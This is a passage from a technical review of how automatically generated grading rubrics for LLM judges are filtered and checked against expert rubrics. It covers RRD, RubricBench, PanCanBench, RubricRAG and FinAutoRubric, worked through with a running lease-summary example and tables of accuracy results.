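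Occasional labeling errors have a limited effect. If a share e of the labels in each group is wrong at random, every discrimination is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 20% of labels wrong, C1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.45 on average and C3 would rise from −0.5 to −0.3, so both would keep the right sign.

Errors that the author model shares with the stronger model are much more harmful. Suppose the dose in the rubric on severe acidosis is wrong, but GPT-4o's response gives that dose and Llama's gives another. The false criterion then has positive discrimination, and the filter keeps it. In RRD's main experiments, GPT-4o was also one of the two author models, so criteria that describe its typical responses were likely to pass the filter.

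*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Portuguese conversations, ranks 16 models and treats the top models as known to be good and the bottom ones as known to be bad. The ranking comes from scores on the criteria under test, so it is not independent evidence about them. One bad criterion among thousands can hardly change the ranking, but a fault that many criteria share, such as a preference for long answers, would affect the ranking and so survive a filter based on it. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria, supplied one of the three reference responses for each conversation, and finished first. It may deserve that place, since two of the three judges also ranked it first when they used a checklist only as guidance and gave each response a single overall score.

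An evaluator can also make a bad response by damaging a good one. *Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications* (Arabzadeh, Huo and colleagues, 2024) used an early form of this test. GPT-4 proposed criteria for tasks such as solving mathematics problems. A component called VerifierAgent then checked whether scores on each criterion were stable over repeated runs and whether they distinguished original solutions from damaged ones. Roy and colleagues describe the damage as deleting random sentences.

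Deleting part of a good response is a useful way to test whether criteria catch missing content, but it is a poor test of whether they catch false content. Deleting the notice period from a good lease summary makes it fail C1, as it should. Neither version says "30 days", so C3 would have a discrimination of zero and look harmless. Deleting the sentence about pets would change none of the six verdicts, which could show the evaluator that a criterion is missing. But if the deleted sentence was padding, the "damaged" response may be better than the original.

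### Building a pair for each criterion

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) generate responses instead of relying on an existing pool. To test a proposed criterion, a model writes a response that satisfies it and the rest of the rubric, then edits the response just enough to violate the proposed criterion. A model then compares the two versions.

This comparison can make an unnecessary criterion look useful. In one example, the task is to pick the prime number from 21, 27 and 29, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Removing the steps leaves only "Answer: (C)", which is worse because it gives no reason. But a response could explain the answer well in one step.

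Yang and colleagues therefore add a second pair of responses. The model writes the best response it can while violating the criterion, then edits it to comply. If the edited version is no better, the criterion is unnecessary. They accept a criterion only if the compliant response is better in both pairs.

The two pairs should give the right answer for several of the lease criteria. Adding headings to an already clear summary probably won't improve it, so C6 fails. C3 also fails, provided the comparing model has the lease, because a response that satisfies both C1 and C3 must contradict itself. Making a summary unclear makes it worse, so C2 passes, even though it had zero discrimination in the pool of eight.

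Yang and colleagues tested whether comparing responses works better than reading the rubric. They had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics, then asked two models to identify the better rubric from either the text or the paired responses.

| Rubrics from | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, text | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, responses | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, text | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, responses |
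|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 72% | 84% | 36% | 77% |
| HealthBench | 40% | 91% | 15% | 76% |
| ResearchQA | 38% | 73% | 34% | 65% |

In five of the six comparisons, models that judged the rubrics by reading their text did worse than guessing, assuming a guess is right half the time. They may have preferred the corrupted rubric because it was longer and looked more complete. This is strong evidence against letting a model approve additional criteria from their wording alone. Natural defects may be harder to detect than planted ones.

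The same advantage appears when the method builds whole rubrics. Averaged over nine sets of response pairs, the full method ranked 79.2% of pairs correctly. Accuracy was 74.3% when the model compared rubric texts instead of responses, 76.1% with only the first pair, and 77.3% with only the second.

These labels still come from a model. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the criteria, wrote and edited the responses, and decided which response was better. If it treats the wrong dose as correct, it can choose the response with that dose in both pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparing model may misjudge responses it can't verify, such as complex code.

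### How RRD builds and filters a rubric

RRD begins with eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The author model reads the task and the samples, then writes an initial rubric. Whenever more than two samples satisfy a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. For example, it might split "explains the notice rules" into one criterion about the length of the notice period and another about the form that notice must take.

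Two filters check the proposals. The misalignment filter compares the stronger and weaker models. In the redundancy filter, a model reads the criteria and rejects a proposal if an existing criterion covers at least 70% of its meaning. The process stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The mathematical argument for these filters treats each criterion as a vote between a good response and a bad one, both chosen at random. The vote is +1 if only the good response satisfies the criterion, −1 if only the bad one does, and 0 otherwise. The average vote equals the criterion's discrimination.

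Write μ for the list of average votes, w for the weights and Σ for the covariance matrix of the noise in the votes, which records how much each vote varies and how strongly votes vary together. The probability that the weighted total favours the wrong response satisfies

P(error) ≤ exp(−(w·μ)² / (2wᵀΣw))

The term w·μ is the weighted sum of the discriminations, so a misaligned criterion such as C3 subtracts from it. The term wᵀΣw grows when criteria tend to make the same mistakes. Better rubrics have a large w·μ and a small wᵀΣw. The derivation assumes that every criterion has positive discrimination, which the misalignment filter is supposed to ensure.

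The formula gives an upper limit on the error, often a loose one. Suppose ten independent criteria each favour the right response 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%. The limit is about 80%, but a majority vote, with ties broken at random, would be wrong only 27% of the time. The limit is useful for seeing which changes should improve a rubric, but it is often too loose to predict the rubric's accuracy.

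### Why ten correlated criteria can be worth fewer than two

If m criteria have the same weight, the same average vote μ, the same noise variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between any two, the bound becomes

P(error) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

The m criteria are therefore equivalent to m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones, the same correction that applies to judges with correlated errors. For example, ten criteria correlated at 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent criteria.

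Adding ten votes multiplies the average by 10, which the bound squares to 100. The variance of the total is the sum of ten individual variances and 90 covariances, one for each ordered pair of different criteria. Each covariance is half as large as a variance, so the sum is 10 + 45 = 55 units. The ratio is 100 / 55, or 1.8, whereas ten independent criteria would give 100 / 10, or 10. Even with a thousand criteria correlated at 0.5, the ratio would stay below 2, which is the ratio for two independent criteria.

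RRD estimates these correlations from verdicts on unlabelled responses and gives less weight to positively correlated criteria. Its "whitened uniform" weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a list of ones. If two criteria are correlated at 0.8 and a third is independent of both, all with equal variance, each of the correlated criteria gets about 0.75 times the third's weight. Together they count as about 1.5 criteria instead of 2. Two near-perfect duplicates would still count as about 1.4, so this method reduces double counting but doesn't replace merging duplicates.

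Roy and colleagues use another measure of redundancy, called effective dimensionality. They calculate the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the scores, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. If pᵢ is the share of the variation in direction i, the measure is

effective dimensionality = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where Σ here means a sum over all directions. Two criteria with identical scores have a value of 1, and two uncorrelated criteria with equal variance have a value of 2. The 20 criteria that Roy and colleagues found in UltraFeedback, before selection by preference, had a value of 15. This doesn't mean that they are as informative as 15 independent votes. Ten criteria correlated at 0.5 have an effective dimensionality of about 5.3, although they are worth only 1.8 votes.

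Matching verdicts also don't prove that two criteria mean the same thing. If every summary either gave the deposit and mentioned pets or did neither, criteria for the two would get identical verdicts, but the tenant needs both facts. When Roy and colleagues merge criteria, they sensibly ask whether any response could score high on one and low on the other. No summary could say how much the deposit is without giving the deposit, so C4 and C5 can merge.

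### What RRD's results show about filtering

The next table shows judges' accuracy on 350 JudgeBench pairs and on PPE, a collection of 10,200 human preferences. Each judge model also wrote its own rubrics.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
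| Written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

GPT-4o was 12.7 points less accurate on JudgeBench with rubrics written from the prompt alone than with no rubric. Ties may explain part of this drop, since a response wins only if its score is higher, and two responses that satisfy the same generic criteria score the same.

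The full method scored 30.4 points higher than the prompt-only rubrics. Showing the author model sample responses accounted for 23.9 of those points, the new weights for 3.3, and splitting and filtering for 3.2, or about 11 of the 350 pairs. Splitting and filtering had a larger effect on PPE, where they raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 6.5 points, from below the no-rubric result to above it.

No ablation in the paper removes either filter, so the filters' contribution is unknown. One ablation changes when the process stops, and accuracy with whitened weights stays between 71.4% and 73.3%. The other changes which models supply the sample responses. Accuracy was 73.3% with GPT-4o and Gemini, 72.4% with Gemini alone, 62.3% with GPT-4o alone and 60.3% with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini's samples probably contained correct answers that GPT-4o would not have produced, so some of the improvement may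 come from those answers rather than from better vetting.

The two judges date from 2024, and newer models may benefit less. When Yang and colleagues repeated RRD with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as author and GPT-4.1-mini as judge, average accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 71.1% for rubrics that the author model wrote in one step. RRD raised accuracy on JudgeBench's reasoning questions from 62.1% to 72.8% but lowered it on safety questions from 86.1% to 76.4%. Yang and colleagues were testing a competing method, and they weighted all criteria equally instead of using RRD's best weighting.

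RRD also improved training. The researchers trained two small models on 4,000 user prompts, with GPT-4o writing the criteria and GPT-OSS-120B judging the responses. Rewards rose by up to 160% with RRD and by 10% to 20% with earlier rubrics, but these percentages are not comparable because each method's reward was based on its own rubric. Scores on separate benchmarks allow a fairer comparison.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | Llama 3.1 8B, BiGGen Bench | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench-Hard |
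|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Rubrics written with sample responses | 79.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

Across all four comparisons, splitting and filtering added 0.4 to 2.1 points and the new weights added 1.5 to 2.5, though the scores are reported without margins of error. Reducing the weight of overlapping criteria was at least as useful as deciding which criteria to keep.

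### Prosa's five filters

Malaquias Junior and colleagues started with 1,000 real conversations and 12,920 criteria. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4 judged responses from all 16 models, and five filters then removed criteria or whole questions.

| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Trivial | Criteria that all 16 models satisfy |
| Impossible | Criteria that no model satisfies |
| Misaligned | Criteria that the two top models fail and the bottom model satisfies |
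| Unstable | Criteria whose verdict changes over three identical runs on one model's response |
| Empty question | Questions with no criteria left |

The first three filters go by the judges' majority vote. Together, the filters removed 4,512 criteria (34.9%) and 19 questions. Malaquias Junior and colleagues don't give a count for each filter, so it is unclear how many criteria were misaligned and how many were merely easy. The misalignment rule is also narrow, because a criterion that the best model satisfies by luck is kept even if most of the good models fail it and most of the bad ones pass.

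After filtering cut the number of criteria from 12,920 to 8,408, the average gap between neighbouring models rose from 2.22 to 3.26 points, or 47%. If the removed criteria had contributed nothing to the gaps, dividing by the smaller number would have raised them by 54%. Rescaling alone can therefore explain the larger gaps, so they do not show that the ranking became more accurate.

Agreement on the ranking is a more meaningful result, but most of the improvement came from introducing criteria, before any filtering. When judges gave each response a single overall score, the two judges who differed most put only 7 of the 16 models in the same place. The figure rose to 14 with unfiltered criteria and 16 with filtered criteria. The filters used these same models and judges, so new models might not produce perfect agreement. Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgement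 for future work.

### Criteria that every response satisfies

Filtering out criteria that don't distinguish between responses can delete a necessary requirement that every response meets. For example, if all 16 models warn about a dangerous drug interaction, Prosa's trivial filter would delete the criterion that requires the warning, as would the second filter in *FinResearchBench II*. Training on the remaining criteria would then not reward a model for continuing to give the warning.

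RRD splits common criteria instead of deleting them, but this can also weaken a safety requirement by surrounding it with narrower ones. Its misalignment filter can fail on sensitive questions, where people may prefer the weaker model's caution or refusal. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* recommends turning the filter off in such cases. Either problem could explain why accuracy on safety questions fell when Yang and colleagues repeated the method, but they did not test the steps separately. Roy and colleagues exclude safety rules from their method because such rules should override preferences.

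A criterion that every available response meets can usually be tested by constructing a response that violates it. For example, if every response includes a drug warning, a model can delete the warning from a good response and an expert can judge whether the result is worse. If it is, the criterion should stay, regardless of how well it separated the original responses. An evaluator who wants a benchmark with large score gaps can report such criteria separately as minimum requirements instead of averaging them into the score.

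### Separating responses for the wrong reason

Positive discrimination shows that a criterion correlates with quality in one pool of responses, not that it measures quality. If the stronger model tends to use headings and the weaker one writes plain paragraphs, C6 will have positive discrimination. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one response correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital and another names the wrong city, but two criteria about style are enough for the wrong answer to score higher.

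Looking for ever finer differences can make this worse. One of RRD's published examples starts with a request for a sales email that is as short as possible. The initial rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical jargon. The final rubric has 30, including criteria for case studies, an analogy, statistical evidence and the specific technologies used. The 100-word limit is gone, though one criterion still mentions conciseness. An email that met all 30 could hardly be short. Two of the criteria reward a mention of better search rankings, an obvious duplicate that the redundancy filter missed.

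Another example asks how many apples are left today, given that there are 10 today and one was eaten yesterday. RRD adds two criteria that reward imaginative storytelling. These criteria may well have distinguished some responses from others, but the user didn't ask for a story.

Reading the criteria against the request would catch all of these faults, so a project should do it before measuring discrimination and again after any step that produces new criteria. It can also compare good and bad responses of similar length and formatting, so that a criterion about style is less likely to seem useful because of an accidental difference between them.

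### Fitting the pool

A filter can also keep criteria that happen to suit a particular set of responses, and the risk is greatest when it compares only one good response with one bad one. Suppose good responses satisfy a sound criterion 60% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time. Only the bad response will satisfy it in 16% of pairs (0.4 × 0.4), so a filter based on one pair would discard about one such criterion in six. If the percentages were reversed, the criterion would be misaligned, but the filter would discard it in only 36% of pairs.

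Estimates of discrimination become more precise with larger pools, but slowly. With 50 good and 50 bad responses, the discrimination of a criterion that half of the responses satisfy has a standard error of 0.1, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.2. That is precise enough to catch C3 but not to distinguish a slightly useful criterion from a useless one.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* acknowledges that repeated splitting can produce criteria about quirks of the sample responses, and relies on the redundancy filter and the stopping rule to limit this. Neither directly checks whether a criterion works on other responses. It is better to select criteria on one part of the pool and measure how well they separate good responses from bad ones on the rest, preferably with responses from models not used in the selection. Roy and colleagues did something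 close to this by testing their criteria on 3,000 new pairs from each collection. Testing on new responses may still miss a criterion that fails only once a model has learned to exploit it.

### Sorting responses for thousands of tasks

Once the responses have labels, the test needs little human work. Generating eight responses to each of the 40,000 questions in the study by Gunjal and colleagues would produce 320,000 responses. Gerek and colleagues paid half a cent per response to judge code. At that rate, scoring all 320,000 would cost about $1,600, plus the cost of generating them.

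Labeling the responses reliably takes the most work. If a person needed five minutes to sort the eight responses to a question, 40,000 questions would take more than 3,300 hours. General criteria like those in *PReMISE* can share labels because the same 20 criteria apply to thousands of pairs, but a criterion about one lease can be tested only on summaries of that lease.

A project could instead use model-generated labels throughout and have experts sort the responses for a random sample of tasks. The experts should work from source material, such as the lease or the medical evidence, because even a specialist's own answer may not be the better one. If the experts' labels and the model's labels give negative values to the same criteria, the cheaper model labels are probably good enough for that kind of task. The sample should include cases where a strong model is likely to be wrong, because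 its labels would let a false criterion pass in those cases.

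## Comparison with rubrics written by experts

Testing criteria on good and bad responses reveals a missing requirement only if some response violates it. An expert-written rubric for the same task, called the reference rubric, reveals omissions directly because an evaluator can look for each of its criteria in the generated rubric. The drawback is the cost of the experts' time.

The evaluator can compare either the criteria in the two rubrics or the scores that the two rubrics give the same responses.

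### Matching criteria by meaning

To compare criteria, a person or a model decides whether each generated criterion means the same as any criterion in the reference rubric. Recall is the share of reference criteria that have a match. The unmatched share is the share of generated criteria that match nothing in the reference rubric. Precision is 1 minus the unmatched share, and F1 combines precision and recall:

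F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a housing lawyer writes four criteria for the lease summary:

- E1 "states 60 days' notice"
- E2 "gives the deposit as 900 euros"
- E3 "mentions the ban on pets"
- E4 "is written in clear English"

The next table matches the six generated criteria to these four, first with a strict rule and then with a loose one. Under the strict rule, two criteria match only if they would accept and reject the same responses. Under the loose rule, they match if they check for the same thing, even if they state different values or none.

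| Generated criterion | Strict match | Loose match |
|---|---|---|
| C1 "states 60 days' notice" | E1 | E1 |
| C2 "is written in clear English" | E4 | E4 |
| C3 "states 30 days' notice" | None | E1 |
| C4 "gives the deposit" | None | E2 |
| C5 "says how much the deposit is" | None | E2 |
| C6 "uses headings" | None | None |
| **Recall** | 2/4 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |
| **Unmatched share** | 4/6 = 67% | 1/6 = 17% |
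| **F1** | 0.40 | 0.79 |

Both rules show that the generated rubric omits the ban on pets. The loose rule nearly doubles F1, partly because it counts the false notice period as a match for the true one. It also counts the duplicates C4 and C5 as two successes. The repaired lease rubric would have an F1 of 1 under either rule.

### Comparing the scores

To compare scores, a judge applies both rubrics to the same responses. With the lawyer's rubric, the good lease summary scores 4/4 and the bad one scores 2/4. With the six generated criteria, the bad summary scores higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.67 for the good one.

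The generated rubric puts the summaries in the wrong order, and each score is off by 0.33, even though the average score is 0.75 with either rubric. An evaluator therefore needs to check the order of the responses and the size of the errors, as well as the average.

Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement on order, is the share of response pairs that both rubrics put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is −1 in the lease example. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the two rubrics' scores for a response, and is 0.33 in the same example.

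Comparing the scores from model-written and expert rubrics doesn't require deciding which criteria match, but it can only test the criteria on the responses available. If every summary mentioned the ban on pets, omitting the criterion that checks for it wouldn't change the ranking of the summaries.

### The accuracy gap in RubricBench

*RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human preference and a human-written rubric. The pairs come from existing collections and cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety.

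Nine annotators, including practitioners and doctoral students, worked on the rubrics. For each task, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone. A senior reviewer then combined their versions, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. A final check removed contradictions and overlaps. Most rubrics have four to six criteria.

Each judge model then chose the better response in each pair under three conditions. The table shows how often each judge's choice matched the human preference.

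| Judge | No rubric | Rubric it wrote | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Writing its own rubric helped every judge, but using one written by humans helped much more. Without a rubric, GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Pro were much better judges than GPT-4o-mini. But replacing these three models' own rubrics with human ones raised their accuracy by 22 to 28 points.

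Generating more criteria did not close the gap with human rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% when it sampled up to 32 rubrics per task. It reached 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, so the human criteria were evidently much better chosen.

The gap was largest on safety tasks, where one method using Gemini 3 Flash reached 25.3% with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. In one case, a user asked for a graphic description of a real singer's body. The human rubric required a refusal, but the generated one rewarded vivid detail, so judges applying it correctly would have preferred the response that complied.

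### Why the gap points to the rubric

A judge might do badly with generated criteria because it misapplies them. To test this, *RubricBench* had two people experienced in language model evaluation compare the responses in 100 of the pairs, using either the human rubrics or rubrics written by Gemini.

| Who compared the responses | Human rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
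| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Accuracy was higher with the human rubric than with the generated one, by 31 points for people and 29 for Gemini. People were only 9 points more accurate than Gemini with the human rubric and 7 points more accurate with the generated one. Gemini's misreading of the criteria probably didn't cause most of the gap between the rubrics, because people would then have done much better than Gemini with the generated one.

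This is strong evidence that the rubrics were at fault. However, people in the study never compared the responses without a rubric, so it cannot show whether the generated rubrics helped them a little or misled them. With 100 pairs, the 61.0% also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

### Hard pairs exaggerate the gap

The 27-point gap applies to unusually hard comparisons. *RubricBench* kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions: the instruction combined several requirements, some of them unstated; the worse response looked more attractive, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long or better formatted; or the responses contained reasoning errors that the final answer did not reveal.

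This selection makes sense for a benchmark, since good and bad rubrics perform too similarly on easy pairs to tell them apart. But it favours human rubrics over generated ones that reward length or polish. Some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing, which would be surprising on ordinary pairs.

The gap between expert and generated rubrics on a project's own tasks depends on how often such traps occur. If a fifth of the tasks were this hard and both kinds of rubric worked equally well on the rest, a 27-point gap would shrink to about 5 points overall. The experiment shows that generated rubrics can fail badly where a judge most needs help, but it doesn't measure how often they fail in normal use.

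### An unmatched criterion is not necessarily wrong

*RubricBench* also matched the criteria from five generation methods to those written by human annotators. Recall ranged from 26.3% to 53.8%, so even the best method, which started from general criteria that people had chosen, missed almost half of what the annotators considered essential.

Between 54.1% and 76.2% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The paper calls this the "hallucination rate", which is misleading because the annotators deliberately wrote short lists of essentials, while three of the five methods produced 13 to 15 criteria per task. A generated rubric with 15 criteria could include each of a human rubric's five criteria once and still have 67% of its criteria unmatched.

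A separate analysis suggests that most unmatched criteria were at least relevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request. It put 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human criteria in the lowest category, which covers irrelevant or invented requirements. This gap is far smaller than the share of unmatched criteria would suggest.

Recall is therefore usually the more informative of the two figures. Low recall suggests omissions, but an evaluator should read the unmatched criteria before calling them errors. The matching is also imperfect. People agreed with the matching model on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria, and the results depend on how the matching prompt defines a match.

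### Good rankings from lenient rubrics

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) compared scores rather than criteria. The benchmark has 3,130 criteria for 282 questions that patients and carers sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. For each question, two oncology fellows (doctors in specialist training) each wrote a rubric independently after seeing responses from four models. Models clarified the wording and merged the two rubrics, keeping criteria that only one fellow had written. A third fellow then decided which criteria to keep and how many points each was worth.

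The researchers had GPT-5 write its own rubrics, using the same writing guidelines the experts had and a similar set of example responses. GPT-5 then graded responses from 22 models with both the experts' rubrics and its own.

The generated rubrics raised the average score by 17.9 points, and Grok-4's score rose from 80.4% to 95.2%. But the ranking barely changed, with 18 of the 22 models moving by at most one place.

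The lease rubric shows how a score can rise without changing the ranking. The two summaries score 4/4 and 2/4 on the lawyer's criteria. Adding four criteria that both easily satisfy raises the scores to 8/8 and 6/8. The good summary still scores higher, but the bad one's score has risen from 50% to 75% with no change to the summary itself.

Generated rubrics like these may be good enough to choose between models. They would be unsafe to use to decide whether a model is ready to advise patients, because a pass mark of 80% would mean something different with each set of rubrics. They would also leave less room to reward improvement in training.

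The cause of the higher scores is less certain. GPT-5 may have written easier criteria, or it may have graded more leniently when applying its own. Zhao and colleagues compared its grading with that of two fellows, but only on the human-written criteria. Having the fellows apply a sample of the generated criteria would distinguish between the two explanations.

The stable ranking is also weaker evidence than it appears. The 22 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5 and scored between 46.5% and 82.3% with the human rubrics. Each score is an average over 282 questions, so errors on individual questions can cancel out. Training usually compares several responses from one model to the same question, so errors are not averaged across questions, and the differences between responses may be small.

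### Similar wording, different scores

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested how closely model-written rubrics agree with physicians' rubrics for individual HealthBench conversations. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, wrote the rubrics. It received only the conversation in the basic setting, and also received physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations in the RubricRAG setting.

| | Conversation only | With similar rubrics |
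|---|---|---|
| Physicians' criteria missed | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Generated criteria unmatched | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Pairs of generated criteria that overlap | 12.6% | 17.0% |
| Correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Average score (0.37 with physicians' rubrics) | −0.04 | 0.41 |

Using similar rubrics as examples helped on every measure except duplication. But the correlation of 0.55 is still modest, and it is based on one response per conversation, so it doesn't show how well the rubrics rank several responses to the same question. In a separate test, rubrics written with similar examples were better than the basic ones at preferring a physician's response to one that a model had written to fit the rubrics of unrelated conversations, though that is probably an easy distinction. Across five benchmarks, *Rubricon*'s scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% better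 than the best competing method's scores did, though a relative gain doesn't show how close the agreement was.

The average of −0.04 shows that generated rubrics can also be far too harsh. One published example, a conversation about complications during labour at a small rural clinic, suggests why. Its basic rubric has five positive criteria totalling 17 points and five negative criteria totalling −17. All five negative criteria describe good behaviour, such as avoiding a definite diagnosis without an examination. A judge that applied the rubric literally would give a perfect response 17 points and then take all 17 away. When the author model had similar rubrics to follow, it made this mistake in only one of five negative criteria.

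Comparing scores makes this error obvious, but matching criteria by meaning could miss it, because a criterion can cover the right subject and have the wrong sign.

Similar wording is an even less reliable sign that criteria match in meaning. When Dhole fine-tuned the author model on physicians' rubrics, a standard measure of word sequences shared between the model's rubrics and the physicians' roughly doubled, from 0.020 to 0.042, but a model's rating of how similar their criteria were in meaning fell from 0.52 to 0.48.

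Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics for judging whether an AI agent has reproduced the experiments in a research paper. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, they converted the rubrics into checklists and compared four ways of generating them. The generated rubrics agreed with the expert ones better on scores than on wording. This is possible because two rubrics can divide the same work into different steps and still reward the same attempts.

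### Covering the topic without the right answer

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *FinAutoRubric* why a match should include the expected value. Their system writes rubrics for financial research questions, such as how much debt a company has relative to its earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol looks up or calculates every figure a correct answer should contain, using only sources from before a fixed date. Claude Opus 5 then reopens the sources and repeats the calculations. Experts write the general guidance that both models follow, and a person steps in if a rubric fails the automatic checks.

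The researchers compared the system with five other methods on three benchmarks that have expert rubrics. The next table gives results for three of the six methods on one benchmark, BigFinanceBench, with 50 questions and eight responses to each. Direct generation gets a rubric from the author model in one call. Qworld expands the question into different scenarios and perspectives before writing criteria.

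| | Direct generation | Qworld | FinAutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert criteria covered, any value | 65.1% | 91.8% | 77.7% |
| Expert criteria covered, same value | 32.5% | 24.1% | 60.8% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 26.3 | 26.1 | 19.0 |

Qworld covered almost everything the experts asked about, but its ranking of the responses was the worst of the six methods. Its criteria usually named the right quantity without giving the right figure, as "gives the deposit" did in the lease rubric.

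FinAutoRubric did best on the last three measures. Ignoring ties, its tau of 0.62 means that it put about 81% of response pairs in the same order as the expert rubric. On Finance Agent Benchmark, it also had the best ranking and the smallest error, but its lead over the strongest competitor was too small to distinguish from chance. On FrontierFinance, EvalAgent was slightly ahead on both measures, but chance could explain that lead too. Expert rubrics take up to an hour of work per question for the writer and 50 minutes for the reviewers.

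### When analysts preferred the generated rubrics

All these comparisons treat the expert rubric as correct. Lee and colleagues tested that assumption by showing three financial analysts two anonymous rubrics for each of 45 questions, one written by experts and one written by a model. Each analyst chose the rubric they would rather grade with.

| Benchmark | Preferred generated | Tie | Preferred expert |
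|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| FrontierFinance | 42 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 33 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | **107** | **7** | **21** |

The analysts preferred the generated rubric in 79% of their 135 judgments. The preference was strongest on FrontierFinance, where the generated and expert rubrics had produced the most different rankings of responses. The expert rubrics there often required facts that the question had not asked for, so some of the difference may have come from flaws in the expert rubrics.

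Three of the 45 expert rubrics also contained factual errors. One listed two parts of Intel's business as having shrunk in 2024 when both had grown. Another used Tesla's third-quarter sales figure as the fourth-quarter one. If a generated criterion is correct where the expert's is wrong, matching counts the generated criterion as unmatched and the expert's as missing from the generated rubric.

The analysts' preference does not establish that generated rubrics are generally better. The analysts worked for the organisation that developed the system, so they may have shared the preferences built into its guidance. The two kinds of rubric used different point scales, which could have helped analysts tell them apart. Lee and colleagues also did not count factual errors in the generated rubrics, so there is no count to compare with the three errors. Finally, the generated rubrics came from an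 elaborate system with web access and a second model checking its work, so the preference may not extend to rubrics written from a single prompt.

### Whether expert rubrics deserve to be the standard

Experts disagree about what makes a good rubric. One of the analysts wanted most of the points for the final answer, because an unfinished analysis is of little use to a client. Another wanted credit for each step, so that a grader could see where a calculation went wrong. All three analysts gave the same verdict on only 23 of the 45 questions, though at least two agreed on 44.

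Experts also disagree when they apply the same criteria. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, two oncology fellows graded 424 criteria and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.52, about the same as GPT-5's average agreement with them (0.53). Expert rubrics can have other faults too. For example, Qi and colleagues found weights that may be backwards.

How a project combines its experts' criteria also affects the result. *RubricBench* kept only criteria on which two annotators agreed, whereas Zhao and colleagues also kept those that only one fellow had written, subject to a final review. Suppose two experts each write six criteria and have three in common, and a model writes those three plus two that only the first expert wrote.

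| Reference rubric | Recall | Unmatched share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three shared criteria | 100% | 0.40 |
| All nine criteria from both experts | 56% | 0 |
| The first expert's six | 83% | 0 |
| The second expert's six | 50% | 0.40 |

The same generated rubric can look complete or seriously deficient depending on which expert's rubric it is compared with. For example, it might have a recall of 50% against one expert's rubric, meaning that it covers half of that expert's criteria, but a second expert's rubric might also cover only half of them. An evaluator can't tell whether 50% is poor or as good as a second expert's recall without knowing how well two experts match each other. Having two experts write separate rubrics for some of the tasks would provide that comparison.

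Even two experts can leave out valid criteria. A rubric for patients' questions can't list every false statement a model might make, so Zhao and colleagues checked facts separately. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score, at 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models. Llama 3.1 8B called a chemotherapy drug a targeted therapy, an error no criterion covered.

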